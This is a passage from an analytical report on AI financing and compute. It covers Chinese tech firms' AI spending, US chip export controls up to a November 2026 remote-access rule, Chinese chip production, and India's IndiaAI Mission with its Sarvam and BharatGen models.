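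ByteDance is not on the list, yet Rhodium calls its enlarged spending plan the biggest contributor to this year's growth, so the 932 billion yuan must include it. A rough calculation supports this. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent 208 billion yuan in the first half of the year, or about 416 billion at an annual rate. If ByteDance were excluded, Huawei, the three telecoms companies and six much smaller firms would have to spend the other 516 billion, more than the three internet companies combined.

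Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported in May that ByteDance was considering capital spending of up to $70 billion, or about 470 billion yuan. Adding that to the 416 billion would leave only 46 billion of Rhodium's total for everyone else, so Rhodium probably counts a smaller amount for ByteDance. The credit-rating agency Moody's reaches a similar total of about $140 billion for leading Chinese technology companies, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*.

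Revenue from models covers less than 8% of this year's spending. The comparison is imperfect because the revenue figure includes DeepSeek and Moonshot, which are not in the sample of 13, and leaves out what AI adds to advertising and cloud sales. It also sets one year's revenue against spending on data centres that last for several years. But even if AI added as much to advertising and cloud sales as the models bring in, the total would cover only about a sixth of this year's spending.

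The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu (the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure) fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. AI caused only part of this. Alibaba has also been in a price war with JD.com and Meituan, which helped cut its shopping business's profit by 44% in its last financial year. In the April–June quarter, Alibaba's capital expenditure rose 75% and its net profit fell 75%, and it then raised about $10.2 billion by selling new shares, according to Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*.

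ByteDance earned about $50 billion in profit in 2025 and planned to fund much of this year's spending from it. In September it also reportedly borrowed $29.6 billion from about 30 banks outside mainland China. Bank loans are cheap for companies of this size. Tencent's long-term yuan loans had a median interest rate of 2.8% in 2025, while the five largest American cloud companies paid about 4.4% on their long-term bonds. However, Caixin reports that Moody's considers financing conditions much better in the United States, because American companies have higher share prices and a deeper bond market.

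Rhodium expects the state to keep investing more in chips than in labs, even if it invests more aggressively. Past spending supports this view. Since 2023, government funds and investment platforms have provided 47% of equity investment in AI chips and servers, and banks, mostly state-owned, another 14%. Private investors have provided most of the money for models and applications. Investing in chips also serves the government's goal of replacing foreign technology.

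DeepSeek's second round, which came just after this forecast, makes it less certain. State investors provided 27% of that round, slightly more than their estimated 25% share of direct investment in Chinese AI as a whole. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* argues that government funding now has a disproportionate influence on what companies build. That seems too strong for the leading labs, because Liang and Yang still control theirs and the state invested in DeepSeek years after the company had chosen its aims and methods. It would take a few more rounds like DeepSeek's to show a new policy.

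Wright told The New York Times that in the long run, money would probably limit China's AI more than chips would. The two limits are hard to separate, because a shortage of chips leads to a shortage of money when DeepSeek has to pay five times the foreign price for a server.

### Many labs instead of one rich one

Mehran Gul argues in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026) that comparing the budgets of individual companies misses China's main advantage. Gul writes that three US companies compete at the frontier, whereas dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models. If one or two of the Chinese companies fail, the others carry on, and different companies can lead in different fields, as ByteDance has done in video.

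New competitors have come from unexpected industries. Xiaomi, which makes phones and household appliances, released its first MiMo model in 2025, and within a year its models handled almost a fifth of the text on OpenRouter. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026 and reached the top three there by the end of the month. But these rankings measure use, and programmers often choose a model because it is cheap, so a high ranking does not mean that Xiaomi or Meituan can match the best American models.

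The scaling rule described earlier suggests that if one lab's compute were split equally among ten labs, each would have a prediction error about 14% higher than the single lab's. That is a real disadvantage at the frontier, but the country gets ten teams trying different ideas. Most research compute goes into experiments, so labs can save each other money by publishing what they learn. DeepSeek's reports on V3 and R1 have already helped its competitors in this way.

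This is the best argument for Gul's view, but it depends on the labs staying open. If more of them follow Alibaba and keep their best models and methods secret, they will have to repeat one another's experiments with much less money than OpenAI or Anthropic has. Venture investors put more than $380 billion into American AI companies between 2023 and 2026 and barely a tenth of that into Chinese ones, according to *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models* (Yap, 2026). Yap runs a financing firm's Asian business, so he has an interest in pointing out the shortage, but the figures come from Boston Consulting Group.

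Gul also says that China's AI industry has no single point of failure, which is probably true of its technology but less true of its funding. Tencent has a stake in all the leading start-ups that WireScreen examined, and most of these start-ups need a strong stock market to pay for their next models. A long fall in share prices would hurt them all at once, while ByteDance could continue for some time on its own profits.

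## Chips and export controls: what limits Chinese training runs, 2022 to November 2026

DeepSeek has to pay five times the usual price for a server, mainly because of American law. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these controls, has rewritten them many times. In January 2026 it made it possible to sell one powerful chip to China again, and in November it made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced AI chips abroad.

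### The rules from 2022 to 2025

The first rule, of October 7, 2022, covered advanced AI chips, computers containing them, chip-making equipment and some work by Americans for Chinese chipmakers, according to a later BIS summary. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded limits on both its speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia's H800 stayed within the data exchange limit because its connections were slowed.

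*Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, criticises this design. Manufacturers could understate the connection speed or sell chips whose speed the buyer could change later. Officials also underestimated how far developers could get with large numbers of weaker chips, and what Chinese factories could make. The controls were meant to stop China's chipmakers at the 14- or 16-nanometre generation (smaller numbers mean newer technology), but in September 2023 Huawei put a 7-nanometre processor from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC into a phone.

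In October 2023 BIS stopped using connection speed as a test, which brought the H800 under the controls, according to Access Partnership's *Access Alert*. It also began to require a licence for sales to any company headquartered in China, wherever the buyer was, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. BIS repeated this requirement in its May 2026 *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could not buy an H100 without a licence, but it could rent one from a Malaysian company. In December 2024 BIS also restricted the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

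The US government changed its chip export rules several times in 2025, which made it hard for Chinese labs planning clusters for the following year to predict which chips would be legal. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. In April officials stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a slower chip made for China, but in August they agreed to license it in return for 15% of the revenue. In September BIS extended its controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies. It suspended that rule in November and has since extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026).

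### The H200 needed permission from two governments

Nvidia's H200 has about the same top speed as the H100 but more memory. Until January 2026, BIS refused almost all applications to sell such chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this presumption of denial with case-by-case review. According to the Federal Register (2026), buyers must screen the people who use the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test every shipment. A blog post by the data-centre contractor Introl, *BIS Export Policy Shift*, also lists a 25% tariff and a 50% cap on volume.

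Beijing then held up the imports itself, to protect Chinese chipmakers. In July 2026 it was reportedly considering purchases of 200,000 H200s, less than half of what Chinese companies had asked for (Zafar, 2026, *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*). Analysts told the South China Morning Post that the government wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" (Feng, 2026, *Game-changer?*). That month Jeffrey Kessler, the US export controls chief, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had arrived in China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

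By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 H200s each. The United States had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted them to keep most of the chips outside the mainland. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), a Reuters report based on the Financial Times, adds that regulators suggested Hong Kong. However, Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Nvidia's November forecast for the next quarter assumed no revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centres, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

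So it is wrong to blame American controls for the whole shortage in 2026. Washington had approved far more H200s than Beijing let in.

### The rule of November 2026

Renting chips was the biggest gap in the controls. BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore legally use a data centre in Malaysia to rent chips it could not buy. The House of Representatives passed a bill on January 12, 2026 that would give BIS power over remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, but the Senate has not passed it.

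The US government acted without waiting for the Senate. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19 as an interim final rule, so it applies while the public can still comment. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, as a recent executive order requires, but it covers ordinary AI chips.

Its main part applies to data centres outside the United States. Anyone who exports or passes on advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China. The same requirement applies if the computing power goes to companies with a Chinese parent, or to companies from Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia.

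BIS measures the amount in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The limit is 12 million:

12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 chips

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes how BIS tried to prevent evasion. Data centres that share work as one system count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between two buildings. A data centre that bought its chips for European customers needs a licence before it uses them to serve Chinese customers. Operators that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence, so the rule may not yet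 have removed many chips from Chinese labs.

An exemption covers commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products people see. It should help ByteDance, whose apps depend on these systems. It will also be hard to police, because the same chips can train language models at other times.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt if the seller reports the shipments. A US cloud company can therefore still build in Malaysia without this licence, but it needs the other licence to rent more than 750 H200s there to a Chinese lab. A third set of changes makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

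BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just criticised the Commerce Department for acting too slowly against Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary may have waited to avoid a row with China, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Associated Press, in ABC News, 2026).

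BIS will judge applications to serve Chinese companies case by case. If relations with Beijing are good, it could approve many of them, making the rule much weaker in practice than as written.

### Where Chinese labs get their chips

The table applies the earlier figures for an H100-class chip (a peak of 10^15 operations a second, 30% of which is achieved) to training runs the size of those for V3 and Grok 4.

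| Number of chips | Example | A run like V3's | A run like Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | Most that a data centre can rent to Chinese companies without a licence | 5.6 months | 70 years |
| 10,000 | H200s that ByteDance had received by August 2026 | 13 days | 5.3 years |
| 100,000 | H200s that the US has cleared ByteDance to buy | 31 hours | 6 months |
| 1.5 million | Colossus 2 in Memphis | 2 hours | 13 days |

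The shortest times are theoretical, since a small run could not use a million chips efficiently. The first row shows that BIS's limit was sensible if the aim was to stop frontier training and spare small developers, because a start-up could still rent enough chips in one place to train a model like V3 in half a year.

Some Chinese labs still have chips they bought legally, such as High-Flyer's A100s and DeepSeek's H800s. These still work, but an A100 is only about a third as fast as an H100, and frontier training runs keep growing.

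Chinese companies began renting chips abroad early. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlytek, a blacklisted speech-recognition company, rented A100s through third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies. Nobody has published a reliable total for the chips that Chinese labs use this way, so it is difficult to predict how much the November rule will hurt them.

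Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia, which was legal until the November rule, and US authorities are investigating whether it also diverted chips to China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former head. A headline in The Information, visible alongside its article *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, links Alice Huang to more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. At $20,000 to $70,000 a chip, depending on the generation and how much of the server is included, that would be 100,000 to 350,000 chips. Even the lower figure is five times the number of H200s that ByteDance and Tencent had received by August.

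Chinese server prices also suggest that smuggling continues. The United States has not allowed sales of Nvidia's B300 to China, yet servers containing it have a market price there. The high price suggests that smugglers bring in far fewer servers than buyers want.

### How many chips China can make

Estimates of Huawei's output have varied widely. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later Bloomberg reported that Huawei would make roughly 300,000 of its best model, the Ascend 910C, in 2025 and planned 600,000 for 2026.

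Chinese data centres received about 2.008 million AI accelerators of all makes in the first half of 2026, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026). The article appeared in Global Times, a state newspaper that promotes Chinese technology, so its figures need some caution. It says the domestic share is rising but gives no percentage. Analysts quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect that share to reach 90%. At 90%, Chinese companies would have supplied 1.8 million of the accelerators, but this is an upper estimate. The total also counts a modest chip for answering chatbot questions the same as a powerful one for training.

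Total computing power is a better measure. Chi and Xu put China's "intelligent computing power" at 2,592 exaflops at the end of September, up 146% in a year. If that means 16-bit operations, it equals about 2.6 million H100s, which is less than twice the computing power of Colossus 2.

Factory capacity is one bottleneck. In July, TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%* estimated that Huawei would take 43% of SMIC's advanced production capacity in 2026 and its competitor Cambricon 11%. Fifteen Chinese chip companies compete for that capacity, so making a good new chip mostly means making fewer of another company's chips. Alibaba's own chips face the same limit unless foreign factories make them.

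Memory is another bottleneck. In September Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). In early December it asked possible customers for that version to supply their own high-bandwidth memory (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*), which suggests that Huawei could not get enough itself. Its researchers plan to present a custom memory with twice as many data connections as the current standard, HBM4, at a conference in February 2027, but a conference paper would not show that Huawei can make the memory in the millions.

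Huawei's chips are also slower than Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis put the 910C's top speed at about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, four-fifths of the H100's. Under Huawei's 2025 plan, the Ascend 960 would have about the same 8-bit speed as the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022.

Even so, Chinese companies now train fairly large models on these chips. State-owned China Telecom trained Xing4.1-Preview, which has 285 billion parameters (17 billion active), on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. Engineers changed the model's design to suit the chip, which is relatively weak at some types of calculation, and increased training speed by 15–30%. Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 on 50,000 domestic accelerators. If each matched an H100, that cluster would need about a year for a run like Grok 4's, which is too long when competitors release new models every few months.

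Domestic chips may do better at running models for customers. On December 1 DeepSeek released DeepInfer, its software for running models on Ascend chips. Global Times reports that one chip brought in about 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices, compared with the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for renting an H800. The 118 yuan is revenue, not profit, and presumably depends on a steady stream of paying users. But each Ascend used to serve customers can free a scarce Nvidia chip for training.

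### MiniMax M4

MiniMax presented its M4 model in Shanghai on December 6, 2026, and its founder, Yan Junjie, scored it 50 out of 100. According to Chi and Xu, he named limited computing power as the biggest constraint and promised a stronger version soon. Founders rarely rate their own products so harshly, but Yan runs a listed company, and a chip shortage is easier to explain to investors than a mistake by his team.

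MiniMax redesigned M4 around the hardware it could get. In ordinary attention, a model compares each token with all the earlier ones, which takes a great deal of computation in long texts. M4 uses sparse attention, which selects only a small part of the text for this comparison. Yan put that part at about 0.2%, which would be about 200 tokens in a text of 100,000. MiniMax also used solid-state drives as part of the calculation for the first time. They are much slower than high-bandwidth memory, but they are cheap, hold far more and are easy to buy in China.

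Yan said that these changes had made M4 55 times as efficient as two months earlier, but the report does not explain what he measured. If sparse attention cut the cost of attention to 0.2% and nothing else changed, attention must have taken a share *f* of the original work such that:

1 / (1 − f + 0.002f) = 55, which gives f ≈ 0.98

Attention takes up 98% of the work only with extremely long texts, so Yan's figure probably describes a favourable case or combines several improvements. It does not mean that MiniMax could train a model with 55 times fewer chips.

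### Do the controls hold China back or help its chipmakers?

Amodei and other supporters argue that the controls keep Chinese labs from training the largest models. Jensen Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said that they had given Chinese competitors the energy and government support to develop faster. Both men had a commercial interest in the policy.

Yan's complaint, like Liang's in 2024, is weak evidence for Amodei's side, since American labs also want more chips than they have. Much better evidence is that a B300 server costs five times as much in China as in other countries. Chinese companies also asked for more than 400,000 H200s in 2026, although the H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip. They would hardly have done so if Huawei could have sold them enough equivalent chips.

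Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* that the two companies are set to dominate Chinese AI servers, and James (2026) argues in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the H200 arrived too late for Nvidia to recover. Huang's side can cite both, but market share is a poor test, because domestic companies would have 100% of the market if Nvidia sold nothing in China, even if they made no extra chips. Beijing also wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and it has since kept out Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to sell.

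The controls have probably helped Chinese chipmakers by giving labs a reason to adapt their models and software to chips they would otherwise have ignored. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence now has software that works with 35 types of chip from 21 companies. Schaefer writes in the DigiChina forum that the controls have also pushed the government towards policies for using existing hardware more efficiently. Efficiency has a limited effect on the gap with American labs, however, because they can copy any published method and apply it to far larger clusters.

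Both sides can be right about different periods. In 2023 Rhodium Group's *All in* described the stricter rules as a bet that time was on America's side while China tried to replace American technology. So far the controls have delayed China's largest training runs more than domestic chips have helped them. Whether that continues depends heavily on Huawei's ability to produce its own memory in large quantities. If it can, the controls will lose much of their effect on training, and the United States will have lost a large market.

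Rhodium's Logan Wright expects money to become the tighter limit in the long run. For now, the controls are the more serious problem for DeepSeek, whose two funding rounds would buy about 65,000 B300s at the Chinese price but at least 320,000 at the price elsewhere. Wright's case is stronger for the country as a whole. Nvidia says its data-centre business earned $107.6 billion in the three months to October, more than three-quarters of what Rhodium expects Chinese companies to spend on AI infrastructure in all of 2026. Even with unrestricted access to chips, those companies could not match American clusters unless investors or the state gave them several times as much money.

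## India from 2024 to 2026: subsidised computing, small national models and the large firms

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 and gave it ₹10,371.92 crore (about ₹104 billion, or $1.25 billion at the time) over five years. That would pay for one next-generation frontier training run at the lowest price Bengio and colleagues expected. Instead, a division of the electronics and IT ministry splits the money among computing, foundation models, datasets, applications, training for students, finance for start-ups and safety research.

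In February 2026, several of India's largest companies announced plans to invest far bigger sums in AI at the India AI Impact Summit in Delhi, the fourth in a series of government summits on AI that began in Britain in 2023. Most of that money is for data centres, and much of the computing power in them will serve American companies.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

The Mission first aimed to offer 10,000 GPUs, the chips that train most AI models. By the end of 2025 it had 38,000, according to PIB's *Transforming India with AI* (2025), a briefing from the government's press office. Private cloud companies offer these chips through a government portal; the government did not buy them. Fifteen companies had signed up by August 2026. Start-ups and researchers apply to use the chips at a reduced price.

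PIB gives the subsidised price of computing as ₹65 an hour, about $0.70. Its *India AI Stack* (February 2026) gives a less precise figure of under ₹100, compared with more than ₹200 elsewhere in the world.

Accounts of the subsidy differ. PIB describes support for up to 25% of a start-up's computing costs through a mix of grants and equity, which can give the state a small stake. Kanchwala reports in *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* that, according to Pratyush Kumar, a co-founder of the start-up Sarvam AI, about 20 start-ups received a 40% discount and the government paid the cloud companies directly. The two figures may describe different parts of the scheme.

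If ₹65 is the price after a 40% discount, the full price is about ₹108, just over half the world price PIB quotes. In that case, competition between the cloud companies or a large number of older chips in the pool would explain more of the low price than the subsidy does.

Renting means the government won't own thousands of outdated chips in a few years. But the chips belong to 15 companies and don't form a single cluster. Even if every chip in the pool matched an H100, all 38,000 together would have about 2.5% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Memphis.

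By August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects for a total of 9.3 million chip-hours, according to a reply in Parliament reported in ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That total would keep the whole pool of chips busy for only ten days. The average project gets about 39,000 hours, equivalent to four or five chips for a year, which is useful for a university group but far too little for a large model.

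The 9.3 million hours probably leave out most of what the larger model developers use. The Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru, puts the computing subsidy at more than ₹1,100 crore by early 2026. That would be almost ₹1,200 for each of the 9.3 million hours, several times what it costs to rent a chip anywhere.

The state also plans its own secure cluster of 3,000 new chips for strategic uses, and it has ordered a system with about 1.1 exaflops for a government data centre in Delhi. If that figure refers to 16-bit operations, the system will match about 1,100 H100s.

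### Twelve teams, then twenty

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the technology minister, called for proposals in January 2025 and received more than 500. The Mission chose Sarvam first, in April, and then Soket AI, Gnani AI and Gan AI. In September the government presented eight more teams: BharatGen, Avataar AI, Zenteiq, Genloop, Intellihealth, Shodh AI, Fractal Analytics and Tech Mahindra.

PIB names the 12 winners but gives no scores or reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether the choice was good. The list suggests officials wanted variety. It includes a consortium led by a public university (BharatGen), a large IT company (Tech Mahindra), and specialists in speech, video and medicine. By August 2026 the number of supported proposals had grown to 20, of which 12 were for large models that handle several types of data and eight were for small language models. Applicants keep the intellectual property.

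Spreading the support like this trains more engineers and reduces the damage if one team fails, but it leaves no team with enough computing power to approach the frontier.

The government launched the Chariot-1 models on November 26, 2026, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Faisal's *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages* (2026) describes their developer as one of the first four teams selected, although it was founded only in 2026. This is probably because one of its founders, Suvrat Bhooshan, also founded Gan AI, which was one of those four. Sarvam and BharatGen had released their models months earlier, so the headline's description of Chariot-1 as India's first is wrong.

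### How much of the money India has spent

The Takshashila Institution compiled the Mission's yearly figures from budget documents. They are in crores of rupees, for financial years that begin in April.

| Year | Budgeted | Latest figure for spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | – | 19.24 (actual) |
| 2025–26 | 2,000 | 800 (revised estimate) |
| 2026–27 | 1,000 | – |

If the Mission spends its whole budget for 2026–27, it will have used about ₹1,819 crore in three years, or 17.5% of the announced sum. To use the rest in the remaining two years, it would have to spend almost ₹4,300 crore a year, more than twice its total for the first three years.

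The think tank describes the ₹1,100 crore in computing subsidies as "disbursed", but the Mission spent only ₹819 crore in total in its first two years. The larger figure must include subsidies promised for hours that developers have not yet used. This may also explain some of the underspending, since the government pays the subsidy only when somebody rents a chip.

Indian press reports also mentioned a plan to double the Mission's outlay, but the figures showed no increase by the autumn of 2026. In October, Business Today's *India invested just $15 billion in AI against $757 billion in US* (2026) still described a ₹10,371-crore mission. A second phase may come, but a larger outlay would make little difference while the ministry spends so little of the first one.

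A separate government fund for research and development, worth ₹1 lakh crore (₹1 trillion) over six years, can also support AI. It offers cheap long-term loans, and sometimes equity, to private companies with technologies close to the market. The government also cut this fund's 2025–26 allocation, from ₹20,000 crore to ₹3,000 crore.

More than 85% of the computing subsidy has gone towards Indian generative models, and computing is due to receive over 40% of the Mission's total outlay. In *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026), Sahdev objects that computing power gets cheaper without India's help, and would rather fund Indian-language data because he thinks nobody else will collect it. A given level of performance does get cheaper every year. But he writes as though India were buying the chips, when it mostly subsidises their rental, and a team that waits for prices to fall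 gains no experience of training models in the meantime. His point about data is stronger, as BharatGen's training data shows.

### Four models in outline

The best-documented models from the Mission are all mixture-of-experts models that their developers trained from scratch.

| | Sarvam 105B | Sarvam 30B | BharatGen Param2 | Chariot-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 106 billion | 32 billion | 17 billion | 11 billion |
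| Active parameters | 10.3 billion | 2.4 billion | 2.4 billion | 4 billion |
| Training tokens | 12 trillion | 16 trillion | 22 trillion | – |
| Indian languages | 22 | 22 | 22 | 10 |
| Longest text (tokens) | 128,000 | 65,000 | 4,096 | – |
| Licence | Almost any use | Almost any use | Non-commercial | – |

The rule C ≈ 6 × N × D gives about 7.4 × 10^23 operations for training Sarvam 105B. That is a little over a fifth of the computing used to train DeepSeek's V3 and about one-seven-hundredth of that used for Grok 4. At 30% of an H100's top speed, the run would take about 690,000 chip-hours and cost $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour.

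### Sarvam's models and their scores

Sarvam launched its two models at the Delhi summit on February 18, 2026, according to Padmanabhan's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* (2026). Its previous model, Sarvam M, was based on one from the French company Mistral. Sarvam AI says in *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* that it trained the new models entirely in India on the Mission's chips.

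Sarvam, a company in Bengaluru, benefited from DeepSeek's decision to publish, and many of Sarvam's methods resemble those in DeepSeek's reports. Sarvam 105B saves memory in the same way as V3, both Sarvam models use a similar adjustment to spread work evenly among their experts, and the trial-and-error stage of training resembles R1's. Sarvam also removed questions that the model always or never solved, and gave it more attempts at those from which it might learn most.

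American help was more direct. Nvidia writes that its engineers helped Sarvam build the models and that Sarvam trained them with Nvidia's software. The models are therefore Indian in that an Indian company designed them, chose the data and owns the result, but India could not have made them alone.

Sarvam ran these tests itself. The other three models are open-weight models of similar total size, from Z.ai, OpenAI and Alibaba.

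| Test | Sarvam 105B | GLM-4.5-Air | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 88.3 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 78.7 | 75.0 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6, programming problems | 71.7 | 59.5 | 72.3 | 68.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 45.0 | 57.6 | 50.6 | 34.5 |
| Tau2, customer-service tasks with tools | 68.3 | 53.2 | 65.8 | 55.0 |

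On these figures Sarvam 105B was roughly level with good open models from the summer of 2025. It did worse in outside testing by Artificial Analysis, whose *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gives it 18 points on a combined index, compared with 23 for GLM-4.5-Air and 33 for gpt-oss-120B.

For a new test of Indian languages, Sarvam wrote 110 questions in English, translated them into 22 languages and presented each translation in both the local script and the Latin alphabet, which many Indians use in messages. This produced 4,840 questions. Google's Gemini 3 compared pairs of answers for fluency, correct use of the language, usefulness and length. Sarvam 105B won 90% of the comparisons on average.

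Models score higher on the test if they write naturally in Indian languages, which matters to users. But its questions were translated from English, so they do not test knowledge of India, and Sarvam designed the test for its own product. Sarvam also relied on an American model to recognise good Santali and Manipuri, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that foreign models serve Indians badly.

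The company released an improved version, Sarvam-105B-1711, on November 22, 2026. Kanchwala reports that it averages 73.9 on eight tests of conversational agents. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite averages 74.0 on the same tests, and GPT-6 Luna, from OpenAI, averages 66.3. Both rivals are cheap, light models, well below the best that Google and OpenAI sell.

Sarvam charges ₹25 for a million tokens of output, or $0.28 at about 90 rupees to the dollar. Google charges $0.85, about three times as much, which is a big difference for a company that answers millions of calls. A user on X concluded that Google's model costs more than five times as much, but had wrongly converted ₹25 to $0.15. A compressed version of Sarvam's model also fits on a single Nvidia card with 96 gigabytes of memory, so a bank or ministry could run it on site.

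### BharatGen's Param2

BharatGen grew out of a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, and the government has funded it from the start. Its first model, Param-1, had 2.9 billion parameters and handled English and Hindi. Param2 followed in early 2026 and covers English and all 22 languages listed in India's constitution.

Each expert layer in BharatGen's *Param-2-17B* has 64 experts. Two process every token and are meant to hold what the languages have in common, while the model chooses six others for each token. The model's documentation also lists what went into training.

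| Type of data | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0 trillion | 50% |
| Computer code | 4.3 trillion | 19% |
| Indian languages | 3.5 trillion | 16% |
| Mathematics, instructions, reasoning and technical text | 3.3 trillion | 15% |

A model intended for Indian languages thus learned from three times as much English text as text in all Indian languages combined. The mixture is defensible, because English text helps a model learn facts and reasoning that it can then express in other languages. But it also suggests that good text in Indian languages is hard to find, which supports Sahdev's case for spending more on data.

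BharatGen gives the length of the run as 24 days, or 576 hours, but not the number of chips. Its energy estimate of 258,048 kilowatt-hours makes it possible to work the number out. An H100 draws up to 0.7 kilowatts, and BharatGen added 25% for the rest of the data centre:

258,048 / (0.7 × 1.25) = 294,912 chip-hours

294,912 / 576 = 512 chips

The scaling rule gives 3.2 × 10^23 operations for Param2, which implies that each chip ran at 30% of its top speed. The published numbers are therefore consistent with each other. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $590,000.

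BharatGen also ran its own tests, with every model's step-by-step reasoning turned off.

| Test (% correct) | Param2 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, broad knowledge, in English | 57.8 | 73.1 | 66.4 |
| MMLU in Hindi | 59.2 | 44.5 | 50.3 |
| TriviaQA in ten Indian languages | 73.0 | 54.0 | 71.7 |
| Sanskriti, Indian culture | 66.5 | 74.6 | 75.1 |

Param2 scores much higher than the other two models in Hindi but much lower in English. The comparison may favour Param2, since the other two were built to reason before they answer. Sarvam reports a score of 85.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on the English MMLU, almost 19 points higher than BharatGen measured.

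BharatGen describes this version as an early one that has had no safety training and is not ready for real products. Few people have used it. The government's model library, AIKosh, recorded 94 downloads of BharatGen's *Param2-17B-Thinking* (2026), although 2,283 people or programs downloaded it from Hugging Face in one month. By November 2026 BharatGen had appointed an advisory board to help bring Param2 into wider use. Its members included the head of India's National Stock Exchange and two former deputy chiefs of the armed forces. Kanchwala notes in *BharatGen Adds Bankers, Generals & A Google Engineer To Advisory Board* that the board has no decision-making powers.

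### Do Indian languages need Indian models?

*PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (Pundalik, Sawarkar and colleagues, 2025) argues that most large models under-represent India by design, because developers train them mainly on English and adapt them to other languages afterwards. India has more than 20 official languages and over 100 dialects, and people often switch between two languages in one sentence. The BharatGen team therefore wanted to include Indian languages from the start of training, when a model learns its basic patterns.

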